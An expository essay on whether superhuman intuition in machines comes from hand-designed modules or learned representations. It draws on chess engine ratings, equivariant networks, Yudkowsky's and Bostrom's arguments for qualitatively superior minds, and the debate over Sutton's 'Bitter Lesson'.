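# Hand-designed modules or learned representations as routes to superhuman intuition in machines

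## What is superhuman intuition, and what are the two routes to it?

In artificial intelligence, intuition is an informal name for good judgement in a single pass through a neural network. Each layer of the network transforms the input, a list of numbers, once, and the last layer produces an answer. The network doesn't try out alternatives or write down a chain of reasoning along the way. Its intuition is superhuman when it is better than that of the best people. Intuition of this kind is usually compared to the way people recognise faces, without effort or explicit reasoning. A machine might recognise a stable molecule or a bug in a program in the same way. Arguments for superintelligence by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom depend partly on this possibility.

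A machine could acquire such intuition in two ways. Designers can give it hand-designed modules, parts whose structure encodes what the designers know about a domain. Or they can train a general network with no built-in domain knowledge, so that it develops a learned representation, an internal way of encoding its input.

### Switching off the search in a chess program

Intuition is convenient to measure in chess because the programs have a separate component for it. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, contains a network with two outputs, or heads. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the policy head gives a probability for every legal move, and the value head predicts the result of the game. In ordinary play, a tree search uses both heads. It tries out continuations, spends more effort on moves with a high policy probability, scores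 the positions it reaches with the value head, and chooses a move after hundreds or thousands of visits. To measure intuition alone, the program can be rated in tournaments with the search switched off, always playing the move with the highest policy probability.

On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about 10 points in 11 games. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small network from scratch and rated the same weights with and without search. The network rated 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 searches per move, and 3,251 with 100,000. Search therefore adds nearly 1,600 points, and the program's rating with search is a very poor guide to its intuition. Stronger networks also gain a lot from search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) rated Leela's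 policy head alone at 2,292 and Leela with 400 simulations per move at 2,858.

Chess networks described as "searchless" can still do something close to search. Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own networks to predict how Stockfish, a leading chess engine, would evaluate a move. (Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation.) To choose a move, such a network has to score every legal move separately, which takes roughly 30 passes per position and comes close to a search one move deep. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) measured how much this extra computation helps. Their network rated 2,374 when it picked a move in one pass, which is the rating that measures intuition. It rated 2,466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move, using about twenty times the computation.

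It is hard to establish whether this intuition is superhuman. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues earned a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, warn that ratings depend on the pool of opponents, that online ratings run well above over-the-board ones, and that nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls. They prefer the label "master" to "grandmaster". Beyond Lichess, the only evidence from games against people is a 5–0 result against one player rated above 2,100, reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

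The ratings are also biased against the networks, because a person playing blitz still calculates a few moves ahead. The games therefore compare the network's intuition with human intuition plus some search. The networks may well have better intuition than any human, but neither the ratings nor puzzle scores can show whether they do. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of their network on puzzles alone, it made the largest tactical gains in the study but lost roughly 260 Elo points.

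A single pass can also contain some lookahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the internal numbers of Leela's policy network. In positions where Leela found a single best line, the probe recovered the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found information about positions up to seven moves ahead. This lookahead doesn't always decide the move. Miłosz and colleagues cite work by Sandmann and colleagues in which a related network often computes the winning move in its middle layers, but the final layer replaces it with a safer one.

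This still counts as intuition because the definition limits only the amount of computation, not what the layers do with it. The pass has a fixed number of layers (15 in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied), so it cannot use more computation on a harder position.

### Why the form of the input matters

A fixed budget goes much further when the problem arrives in a convenient form. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, illustrated this in 1969 with a game he called number scrabble. Two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Suppose Ann holds 4, 6 and 8, Ben holds 2, 3 and 9, and it is Ben's move. Most people have to start adding to find out who is winning. Now put the numbers in a square:

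| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **9** | **5** | **1** |
| **4** | **3** | **8** |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three numbers does, so the game is equivalent to noughts and crosses. Ann holds three corners. She can complete the right-hand column with the 1 or a diagonal with the 5. Ben has no winning move and can block only one of these lines.

The list and the square hold the same information but make different operations fast. Simon called such representations informationally equivalent but computationally different. Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, argues that the comparison only makes sense relative to a particular way of using the representation. The square helps people because they spot straight lines at once, but it doesn't help a program that can only add. Likewise, how good an internal code for molecules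 is depends on the question and on which part of the system has to use the code next.

In a neural network, the representation is the set of numbers that one layer passes to the next. The course notes *Principles of Representation Learning* contrast two ways to produce representations. In classical machine learning, people designed the features by hand and trained a simple model on them. In deep learning, training shapes the features too. An encoder turns one kind of raw input into vectors, and a small head computes the answer from them. Engineers can reuse the encoder for other tasks, with a new head for each.

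### What a learner assumes before it sees data

Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, so data alone never determine what a learner should conclude. A learner also needs an inductive bias, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes this definition and adds that at least one of the generalizations that fit the training data gets every new case wrong, so the bias a learner needs is not guaranteed to help.

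Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, give the example of fitting a straight line by least squares, which assumes that a line plus random noise produced the data. A few points are enough if that assumption is true, but if the true relation is a curve, more data will not make the line fit it. Strong biases generally reduce the number of examples a model needs but make it less flexible.

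Symmetry is the bias that matters most for molecules. Consider a network that takes the positions of a molecule's atoms and predicts the molecule's energy and the force on each atom. Turn the molecule by 90 degrees. Its energy should stay the same, and the force arrows should turn by 90 degrees with it. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, write the general requirement as

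f(g·x) = g·f(x)

where x is the input, g is a transformation such as a rotation, and f is the network. A network that satisfies this for every g and every x is equivariant: transforming the input transforms the output in the matching way. Where the output should not change at all, as with energy, the term is invariant.

Ordinary networks do not have this property. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, show why with ReLU, a standard component that replaces negative numbers with zero. If ReLU is applied first to the arrow (1, 1), it returns (1, 1), and a half-turn then gives (−1, −1). If the half-turn comes first, ReLU receives (−1, −1) and returns (0, 0). Because the order changes the result, a network made of such parts has to learn the same physics again in many orientations.

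Designers can either restrict the network to operations that respect rotation or train an unrestricted network on randomly rotated copies of the data, which is called data augmentation. Augmentation gives only approximate symmetry, and it also relies on human knowledge. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) counts it as an inductive bias, because someone has to know which changes to the input are harmless.

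### Transformers and scaling laws

The general architecture in most of these comparisons is the transformer, the design behind language models. It treats its input as a set of elements, or tokens: words, chess squares, atoms. For each token i, a layer computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. It compares the query of token i with the key of every token j and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

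α_ij = softmax_j(q_i·k_j / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors. The new vector for token i is the weighted sum Σ_j α_ij v_j. Any token can therefore draw on any other, and training determines which ones it draws on.

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. This layer is therefore equivariant to permutations. That suits a cloud of atoms but not a sentence, whose meaning depends on word order, so language models add a position code to each token. Position codes can also carry domain knowledge. Monroe and colleagues object to codes that treat the chessboard as one long line, because these put opposite corners as far apart as possible even though a bishop can cross between them in one move. They replaced such codes with a chess-specific one that adapts to the position on the board.

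A scaling law is a fitted formula for how error falls as data, model size or compute grows. In its simplest form,

error = F / C^γ

where C is the compute spent on training, F is the prefactor and γ is the exponent. (Brehmer and colleagues fit a longer version with separate terms for model size and training length.) An invented example shows why the two constants need separate attention. Let γ be 0.2. A module that halves the prefactor then halves the error at every budget, which is worth as much as 32 times the compute, since 2^(1/0.2) = 32. That is a large advantage, and it stays at exactly 32 however far the system grows. Now suppose a rival system starts with twice the prefactor but has an exponent of 0.3. It is worse at first, draws level when C reaches 1,024 units, and is better at every budget after that. A comparison at a single budget can't distinguish these two situations.

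### Hand-designed is a matter of degree

Almost all systems combine hand design and learning. Programs such as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, are among the most hand-designed. People decided which features of a position mattered and wrote the evaluation function by hand.

A domain-specific encoder leaves more to training. Maia-2, a program that predicts the moves human chess players will make, passes the board through a stack of convolutional layers and then applies attention to the result. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter everywhere, so it assumes what Battaglia and colleagues call locality (neighbouring elements belong together) and translation invariance (a pattern means the same wherever it appears). Training chooses the filters but doesn't change these assumptions, even though the second is only roughly true in chess, where a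 pawn one step from promotion plays a different role from a pawn on its starting square.

Exact symmetry constraints encode less about the particular task. Brehmer and colleagues tested the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which represents positions, directions and rotations as 16-dimensional objects. It uses only operations that respect rotations, translations and reflections, so the symmetry holds whatever weights training produces. Its designers had to know that space has no preferred direction, but they didn't need to know about any particular molecule or collision.

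Knowledge can also enter through the training targets, without adding a module to the finished player. Braun's chess network had two auxiliary heads during training, one to predict the search's move preferences at the next turn and one to predict how long the game would last. These heads pushed the shared layers towards features that someone expected to be useful, and Braun removed them before play.

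The network in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors* (2025) is close to the other end. Most models of atoms start from a graph that links atoms by a rule a person chose, such as a maximum distance. This one is an unmodified transformer that takes raw coordinates and must learn which atoms affect which. Its architecture is general, but it is still a specialist model, meaning a model for one domain. People also made some choices about the input, such as dividing space into a three-dimensional grid.

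Even a plain transformer has built-in structure. Brehmer and colleagues, who tested networks on predicting how colliding rigid objects move, say their non-equivariant baseline is hardly "free from inductive biases". It has no positional encodings, so permutation symmetry holds exactly. It also forces each object to keep its shape and restricts half of its attention heads to tokens from the same object. The study therefore compares an equivariant network that has more built-in structure with a baseline that has less.

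The dispute is over which end of this range leads to superhuman intuition. One side expects it to come from structure that designers build in for each domain. The other side, which often cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", expects it to come from general networks that learn their own representations, given enough data and compute.

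## What do arguments for qualitatively superior minds assume about representations?

Both sides of this dispute assume that superhuman intuition would matter a great deal. The argument for this assumption comes from an older debate about whether a machine could be qualitatively smarter than people, not just faster. The argument's central idea is that a machine might simply perceive what people have to work out.

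### Senses that evolution never gave us

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, describes a mind as five layers, each built on the one below: code (or, in people, neurons), sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He uses "sensory modality" to mean a sense such as sight, including all the processing behind the sense organ. A human retina has about 105 million light receptors but sends only about a million nerve fibres to the brain. Before the signal leaves the retina, cells there turn brightness into contrasts between each spot and its surroundings. Later stages extract motion, colour and depth, and eventually whole objects, each stage using the features the previous one found.

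These features allow a mind to recognise the same thing under changing conditions. When a chess pawn is tilted, every receptor may receive a different signal, but you still see the same pawn. Yudkowsky takes a subtler example, colour, from the psychologist Roger Shepard. Natural surfaces differ in roughly five to seven independent ways in how they reflect light, so an eye with three colour channels cannot tell all of them apart. But natural light itself, measured under 622 conditions of weather and time of day, varies in only three ways. Three channels are therefore just enough to cancel out the lighting, so that a surface looks the same colour at noon and at sunset. Designers want the same invariance from a network that predicts a molecule's energy.

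In Yudkowsky's theory, concepts are patterns that a mind abstracts from what its modalities deliver. The mind can match a concept against an image or impose it on one. When Yudkowsky tried to picture a triangular light bulb, he almost immediately saw a glass pyramid with smoothed edges, though he had presumably never seen such a thing. The concept "triangular" has to act on an image that has a shape, and a program that stores "light bulb" only as a symbol linked to other symbols has no such image.

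The same is true of ordinary knowledge about space. If you travel from A to B and then from B to C, you have travelled from A to C. A program without spatial imagery has to store this rule and endlessly many similar ones, while a mind that can picture the route can see them in the picture. Yudkowsky compares such a program to a calculator that stores the answer to every sum. For 32-bit numbers, the calculator would need eighteen billion billion entries, and it would still lack the simple process of adding digits.

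If that is right, a mind without a modality for some domain will form poor concepts there and fall back on deliberation, which is slow. People can reason about how vision works, but they can't interpret a moving scene in real time that way. Yudkowsky thinks people have this problem in domains that evolution did not prepare them for, most of all computer programming. He therefore puts "new sensory modalities" first on his list of probable advantages of other minds over human ones.

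### The codic cortex

Yudkowsky's example is a modality for code, which he calls a codic cortex. In *What is a codic cortex?*, a mailing-list post of 24 May 2000, he wrote that the analogy with the visual cortex was "intended to be exact" (Yudkowsky, 2000). A person reading a program that plays noughts and crosses goes through it line by line, works out what each line should do, and builds up an argument about what the whole program does. Unless the program is very small, the reader loses track and ends up reasoning about what the code is supposed to do. An AI with a codic cortex would take in all the code and its higher-level features at once, as far as its working memory allowed. If a line followed a pointer (a stored memory address) without checking that it led anywhere, the missing check would stand out like an edge in a picture.

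As one way to begin, Yudkowsky suggested running each line of code on a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, to get a statistical picture of its behaviour. He limited the codic cortex to perception, writing, "A codic cortex doesn't write code. It sees code." Goals and designs belong to the layers above it.

The 2002 paper proposes a test of this idea using the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One program can compute the sequence by calling itself, and another by running a loop. The two programs may share almost no text, but a codic cortex should see them as the same piece of code in two orientations, like the tilted pawn. Yudkowsky did not require this to work on all code. He thought a modality that handled every possible program equally well was probably extracting the wrong information, since human vision also works only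 on the orderly scenes that people actually encounter. A fully general version is impossible anyway, because no program can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same thing.

*Sensory modality for code*, a forum post inspired by the paper, looks for the right features of code by analogy with the vision system of a football-playing robot, which finds coloured shapes, assembles them into objects and tracks their positions. Its author proposes to replace pieces of code with black boxes labelled by what they do, then to group those boxes into larger ones. The plan stalls at the labelling, because the system must separate what a piece of code does from how someone happened to write it, which is the Fibonacci problem again. One forum post is weak evidence that finding the right features is too hard, but it does show where the difficulty lies. The designer of the football system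 already knew that the robots' positions mattered and their texture didn't, while nobody had an equivalent list for code.

### Talents that no human has

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) defines a quality superintelligence as a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". He distinguishes it from a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but much faster, and a collective one, which combines many smaller minds. He admits that the notion of quality is murky because nobody has experience of a mind above the human range, so he approaches it through two comparisons.

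One comparison is with animals. Some large animals, such as elephants and whales, probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours. Ants live in large, well-ordered societies, and people have trained chimpanzees and dolphins intensively. Yet none of these animals has developed complex structured language or much ability to plan for the long term. Many distinctively human abilities are highly developed even in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers. Bostrom concludes that the gap comes largely from specific features of the human brain, and that a quality superintelligence would be at least as far above us as we are above these animals.

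The other comparison is with people who lack one particular faculty, such as those with congenital amusia, who can't hum or recognise a simple tune but function normally in most other respects. Bostrom infers that normal talents depend on specialised circuitry as well as general processing power. If some people lack a talent that most others have, there may also be talents that everybody lacks, which he calls "possible but non-realized cognitive talents". He supposes that a system with no more computing power than a human brain could have them. He writes that "we would become superintelligent" if we gained new modules as useful as the ones behind language.

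Bostrom's examples of where this might happen are close to Yudkowsky's. Vision takes an enormous amount of computation but feels effortless because the brain has dedicated machinery for it. For engineering, programming and business strategy, people rely on "clunky general-purpose cognition", and a machine might not have to. Bostrom also mentions a possibility that needs no new module, which is a larger working memory. People can hold only four or five chunks of information in working memory, and a mind that could hold more might directly grasp some complex relationships that people can only work out by calculation.

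### Modules and expertise

Kaj Sotala argues in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) that specialised mental modules are powerful because they exploit the regularities of their domains, whereas a general problem-solver has to search an infinite number of possible solutions. Similarly, many computational problems are intractable in general but have fast algorithms for special cases. A mind that could design new modules for itself might therefore outperform biological minds in any domain, even on equal hardware.

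This is a psychological version of the argument for inductive bias. Like the original, it shows that a learner needs some bias, but not that a person has to supply it. Sotala more or less grants this. A module in his sense need not be innate or sit in one part of the brain, and its domain depends on the formal properties of the information it processes. A network that acquired its specialisation in training could therefore count as a module.

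Sotala (2017) emphasizes learning in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, drawing on research into human experts. In one case from the psychologist Gary Klein, a firefighter's crew sprayed water on what looked like a kitchen fire, with little effect. The room was also too hot and too quiet. The firefighter felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and then the floor collapsed into a burning basement they hadn't known about. At first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. According to Sotala, experts automatically compare a situation with their mental representations of similar ones, and a mismatch produced the firefighter's feeling. Such representations develop through practice with good feedback, which weather forecasters get but intelligence analysts often lack because they never learn whether they were right.

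Sotala sees a close parallel in the features that deep networks learn, but he deliberately leaves aside representations that are better than human ones. He thinks roughly human-like representations might be enough for superhuman capability, given a machine's other advantages, such as following several lines of research at once. That seems right. A machine could beat people at many things without superhuman intuition, and only the stronger claim that it would be qualitatively superior requires better representations.

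### Does a missing faculty matter that much?

A machine with a faculty that people lack would not necessarily be qualitatively superior to them. People with amusia can't recognise tunes, but that doesn't make those who can a higher order of mind. Language is different because almost everything else people do makes use of it. To make a machine qualitatively superior, a new faculty would have to be used as widely as language is, or open up a domain with unusually wide effects. Bostrom includes this requirement by asking for talents that help with a wide range of "strategically relevant tasks". Perception of code could plausibly qualify, since so much else runs on software.

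A more serious objection is that people find substitutes for the faculties they lack. Yudkowsky says that Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to Deep Blue, had no chess cortex. Kasparov instead used his visual cortex and formed very powerful concepts about what he saw. According to Yudkowsky, Deep Blue had no sensory modality for chess either and relied on brute-force search. Search can also make up for a great deal of weak intuition, as it did for Braun's small network.

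Notation is another substitute. Simon's square let people play an arithmetic game by eye, with no new faculty. In forecasting, slow reasoning may beat trained judgement. Sotala describes the "superforecasters" of the Good Judgment Project, volunteers with no special expertise in most of the questions they answered. They broke each question into possible causes and investigated these one by one. They reportedly outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data, though Sotala warns that the comparison rests on an anonymous remark to a newspaper columnist.

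These examples are weaker than they look. Search does so well in chess because the rules let a program try out any continuation exactly and with little computation. The problems that Bostrom expects humans to be unable to solve have many interdependent parts and no steps that anyone can verify separately, so search would help much less. Notation helps only if somebody finds a good way to picture the problem, and Sotala cites the software engineer Fred Brooks, who argued that any visualisation of a program covers only a small part of it. As for the forecasters, intelligence analysis is one of the fields where feedback is too poor for good intuition to develop, so their careful reasoning outperformed only poorly developed intuition.

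A module might still only speed up thought without widening its range, since a patient person with a pencil could compute whatever a network computes in one pass. Bostrom accepts a version of this. He distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which is what it can solve itself, from its indirect reach, which includes whatever it could solve by first building a better mind. People may have the same indirect reach as any superintelligence, so his claim of superiority concerns direct reach. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, therefore describes quality superintelligence as the ability to do tasks that humans can't do "in practice".

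Some invented numbers illustrate how speed can limit what a person can do in practice. Suppose one pass through a network takes a billion multiplications. A person who did one every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need more than 300 years. The benefit of fast judgements also multiplies with each step of a problem. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, with thirty options at each. Someone who has to consider every option faces about 590 trillion sequences, while someone whose intuition reliably cuts the thirty to three faces 59,049. The second person is only quicker at dismissing bad options, but that speed determines whether they can solve the problem.

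This reply preserves the conclusion but blurs the distinction between quality and speed. A fast enough mind could do the calculation the long way, and Bostrom allows that a speed superintelligence could perhaps solve some of the same problems. Yudkowsky's theory offers a way to keep the distinction. The person with the pencil gets the answer, but a mind with the modality also gets raw material for forming new concepts, which widen the range of thoughts it can have. This works only if concepts grow out of perception in the way he describes. His evidence comes from human mental imagery, so it is indirect at best for senses that nobody has.

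### What the representations have to be like

Given these objections, the argument for qualitative superiority requires representations that are better than human ones, work in one pass, cover domains unfamiliar to humans, and can be used by a general reasoner.

Arguments for qualitatively superior minds have to assume representations that are *better than human*. A machine that represented code only as well as a good programmer does might still be faster or cheaper, or run in a million copies, but these advantages would not make its mind qualitatively superior.

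The judgement has to come in one pass because of the substitution objection. If a machine had to search or write out its reasoning to see that two programs were equivalent, it would be using the same kind of substitute that people use, only with more resources. Single-pass judgement also lets a reasoner discard bad options at every step with little computation.

*Unfamiliar domains* can mean domains that evolution gave people no perception of, such as code, even though people understand code quite well and have written a great deal of it. Bostrom also has in mind problems that might require "new representational frameworks" too deep or complicated for people to discover or use. Designers can put into a hand-designed module only what somebody knows, which includes a lot about code but nothing about a framework that no human could discover.

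The last requirement, that a *general reasoner* can use the representation, comes from Yudkowsky's remark that a sensory modality is helpless by itself. He refused to call an optimising compiler or a spreadsheet a modality, however well it handled its material, because it doesn't support concepts and isn't part of a larger mind. The policy network in Leela Chess Zero has the same shortcoming. It may judge positions well, but in ordinary play only Leela's own search uses it. The network would meet the requirement if a mind could draw on it while thinking about something else.

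### Designed by whom?

None of the four requirements concerns where a representation comes from. Bostrom writes of a mind that "had such specialized support" without saying how the mind got it. His talk of modules and dedicated machinery suggests built-in parts, but his argument would work equally well if training produced them. Sotala considers both origins, with a section on designing new modules in 2012 and an emphasis on learned features in 2017.

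Yudkowsky is the exception because he assigns the two methods to different layers. He proposes that programmers specify the modalities directly and that the AI learn its concepts from experience. For an early AI he suggests modalities for Newtonian billiard balls, a Go board of 100 by 100 points, and code, listed from easiest to hardest. Elsewhere in the paper, however, he doubts that a modality for code will be attainable early on. Programmers would build a small virtual world together with the modality for perceiving it. The AI would help improve its own parts only once it was intelligent enough.

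His reason is that sensory modalities are the part of a brain closest to being hardwired, which makes them good candidates for direct programming. He says nearly the opposite about concepts. In his view, a hand-written butterfly concept would lack the richness of a learned one. The AI might be unable to modify it, and would miss the related things it would have learned along the way. "What the AI creates, the AI can use and improve", he writes, and adds that this principle extends far beyond concepts.

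That makes the exemption for modalities look weak. By Yudkowsky's definition, even human modalities get some of their complexity from self-wiring and exposure to the environment, so the brain is not a clear example of hardwired perception. If hand-written concepts are too poor and rigid, hand-written feature detectors might be too, and defenders of the "bitter lesson" would say they usually are.

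## What does the bitter lesson claim, and what do its critics answer?

The best-known argument for leaving such design to training draws on the history of AI. It comes from Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation have ultimately beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. The lesson is bitter because researchers enjoy building their own knowledge into their systems.

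### From cheap computation to general methods

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, so in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more of it becomes available.
2. Search and learning can keep turning extra computation into better performance.
3. Knowledge that researchers build in helps at first, but later progress levels off and the knowledge can even get in the way.
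4. Researchers should therefore build in only "meta-methods", which are methods for finding structure, and let the system find the structure itself.

Cheaper computation alone does not support Sutton's conclusion. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview from 2026, Sutton uses an 18-month doubling time for computing power. The hypothetical module described earlier halved the error at every budget, which was worth 32 times the compute. That is five doublings, so a rival without the module would reach the module's present performance in seven and a half years. But the module's owners can buy the cheaper computation too. If the module only lowers the prefactor, they will still have half the rival's error then and at any later date. Built-in knowledge loses only if it also makes the system worse at using more computation, through either a smaller exponent or a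 floor below which the error cannot fall.

So the argument depends mostly on the premise that built-in knowledge eventually gets in the way. Sutton supports this premise by arguing that time spent encoding knowledge is not spent on general methods, that researchers become psychologically committed to one approach, and that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it less suited to exploiting computation. Only the last of these reasons is about the systems rather than the people who build them, and Sutton grants that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other".

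Sutton also argues, more philosophically, that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex". He thinks researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about contents such as space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. This conflicts directly, at least in principle, with equivariant networks, which have symmetries built into their design.

### What the four examples show

Sutton's first example is chess. He attributes Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of Garry Kasparov to massive, deep search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. In notes on the essay, the writer Michael Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid, because it searched about 200 million positions per second but judged them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from experts who had analysed its predecessors' defeats. The example is also of limited use for the question of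 intuition. Learning played almost no part in Deep Blue, so its victory showed how much search can do but is no evidence that training produces better representations than people do.

Go is much better evidence because programs learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. Researchers had again spent years on methods that used human knowledge and special features of the game, and search at scale again overtook them.

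Sutton's speech recognition example is a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a chain of unseen states and estimate the probabilities from recordings. The statistical methods won, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge. Rogers (2026), in lecture slides on the lesson, quotes the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek's quip that the recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. The example mainly shows that people can be excellent at a task and still describe badly how they do it. That is a good reason to distrust hand-written theories of perception, but a weaker reason to distrust hand-written physics, which doesn't depend on introspection.

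Sutton's computer vision example supports both sides. Early researchers looked for edges or simple solid shapes, or used SIFT, a hand-written method for describing patches of an image. Deep networks replaced all of this with learned features and did much better. But Sutton adds that these networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution is a built-in symmetry, one of the things the essay later advises researchers to leave out.

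Sutton also chose all four histories himself. Nielsen's counterexample is factoring large integers, where algorithms based on human understanding have brought far more progress than faster chips. Nielsen thinks that dismissing this example as not an AI problem comes close to defining AI as whatever human understanding handles badly.

### Three claims in one slogan

People cite the essay for much more than it argues. Buchanan (2026), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, describes scaling as larger models, more data and more compute, which is how many people now understand the lesson. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a 2026 blog post, separates a soft reading, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation, from a hard reading, that scale is all you need. Distinguishing three claims helps in choosing between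 hand-designed modules and learned representations.

The essay's best-supported claim is that general methods win eventually, since each of its histories ends that way. Nielsen complains that "eventually" could mean five years or a hundred, and guesses that AlphaZero's self-taught approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue if someone had tried it in 1997. That vagueness is acceptable in an argument about what minds are possible, but not in a prediction about which route will reach superhuman intuition first.

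The claim that built-in knowledge is harmful has mixed support, because Sutton's essay mostly describes how researchers behave. Whether a piece of knowledge does harm surely depends on whether it is true. A commenter on a reply to Sutton suggested a good aim, which is to encode knowledge that rules out incorrect solutions but not correct ones. The rule that a molecule's energy stays the same when the molecule rotates meets this standard. A rule that atoms beyond a fixed distance never affect each other could exclude correct solutions, because some forces reach further.

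The essay gives least support to the claim that general networks will learn whatever a domain needs, though that claim would help the strongest arguments for superhuman intuition. In all four examples, data were plentiful or a program could generate them, and people could tell whether an answer was right. The rules settle who won a game, and any listener can check a transcript. The examples don't show what happens when measurements are scarce or when nobody can recognise a correct answer. Sutton does write of methods that "can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", but he is describing what researchers ought to build, not reporting a finding about the networks they already have.

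More computation alone cannot close this gap, because a learner still needs a good bias to choose among the many functions that fit its training examples.

### Does the human effort only move elsewhere?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week with *A Better Lesson* (2019), which argues that the supposedly general successes depend on human ingenuity that Sutton doesn't count. Convolution is the obvious example, since people built translation invariance into it. Brooks thinks a network that had to learn this would take many orders of magnitude more computation to train.

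Brooks's other example is colour constancy, human vision's ability to cancel out changes in lighting. A network for self-driving cars misread a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. According to Brooks, no human would make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network had no built-in colour constancy, and it did not learn how camera pixels relate to an object's real colour from tens of millions of training images. Larger and better-labelled datasets might fix this, but then people would be supplying the knowledge through the labels. Brooks calls this "sleight of hand", and makes the same complaint about choosing an architecture and a training regime for each problem.

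This description is right, but it proves less than Brooks wants. Moving the effort changes what people have to know. Almost anyone can label a stop sign, while designing a colour-constancy stage requires a theory of how vision handles changes in lighting. A chemist can likewise measure a molecule without knowing the best internal code for it. This gives learned representations an advantage in domains that people understand poorly, as long as someone can supply the labels. Convolution was useful but not necessary, since vision transformers later did without it when they had enough images.

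Brooks also disputes the premise that computation will keep getting cheaper. He reports that some computer architects were seeing the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretch from one year to twenty. At that rate, the five doublings needed to match the invented module would take a century. Nielsen agrees that Moore's law is slowing but expects specialised chips, new manufacturing methods and larger budgets to make up for much of the slowdown. He guesses that computation per unit cost could still improve a millionfold or more over a few decades. That is about twenty doublings, well over the five needed, so the premise would hold if he is right. Brooks's remaining objection is that learning systems need far more energy and data than people do. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses about 20, and people often learn from a handful of examples.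 This is a fair objection to a research strategy, but it has little bearing on whether such a system could have superhuman intuition.

The psychologist Gary Marcus had made a related case a year before Sutton's essay. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate forms of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would set r and k to zero and a close to it. DeepMind described its self-taught Go program as starting *tabula rasa*, and Marcus objects that none of the three was zero. Programmers supplied the tree search, the convolutional layers, the rules and the structure of the board. They also told the Go program about the board's rotations and reflections, but left this out for chess, where it would be false. Someone had to know the difference.

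Sutton can accept much of this list. Tree search is one of the two meta-methods his essay recommends building in, so its use in AlphaZero is consistent with his argument. Convolution and the board symmetries are harder to reconcile with that argument because they encode facts about the domain.

Marcus's argument that the extra structure explains the program's strength is weaker. It compares the program with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had no tree search and no game rules. Marcus assumes that the Atari system would have failed at Go, and suspects that DeepMind tried it and didn't report the failure, but offers no evidence for the suspicion. Marcus also expected that a system for both kinds of game would need broader innate machinery than either system had. DeepMind's later MuZero used a single design for Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games. It kept the tree search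 but learned its own model of how each game unfolds, so the innate part arguably shrank.

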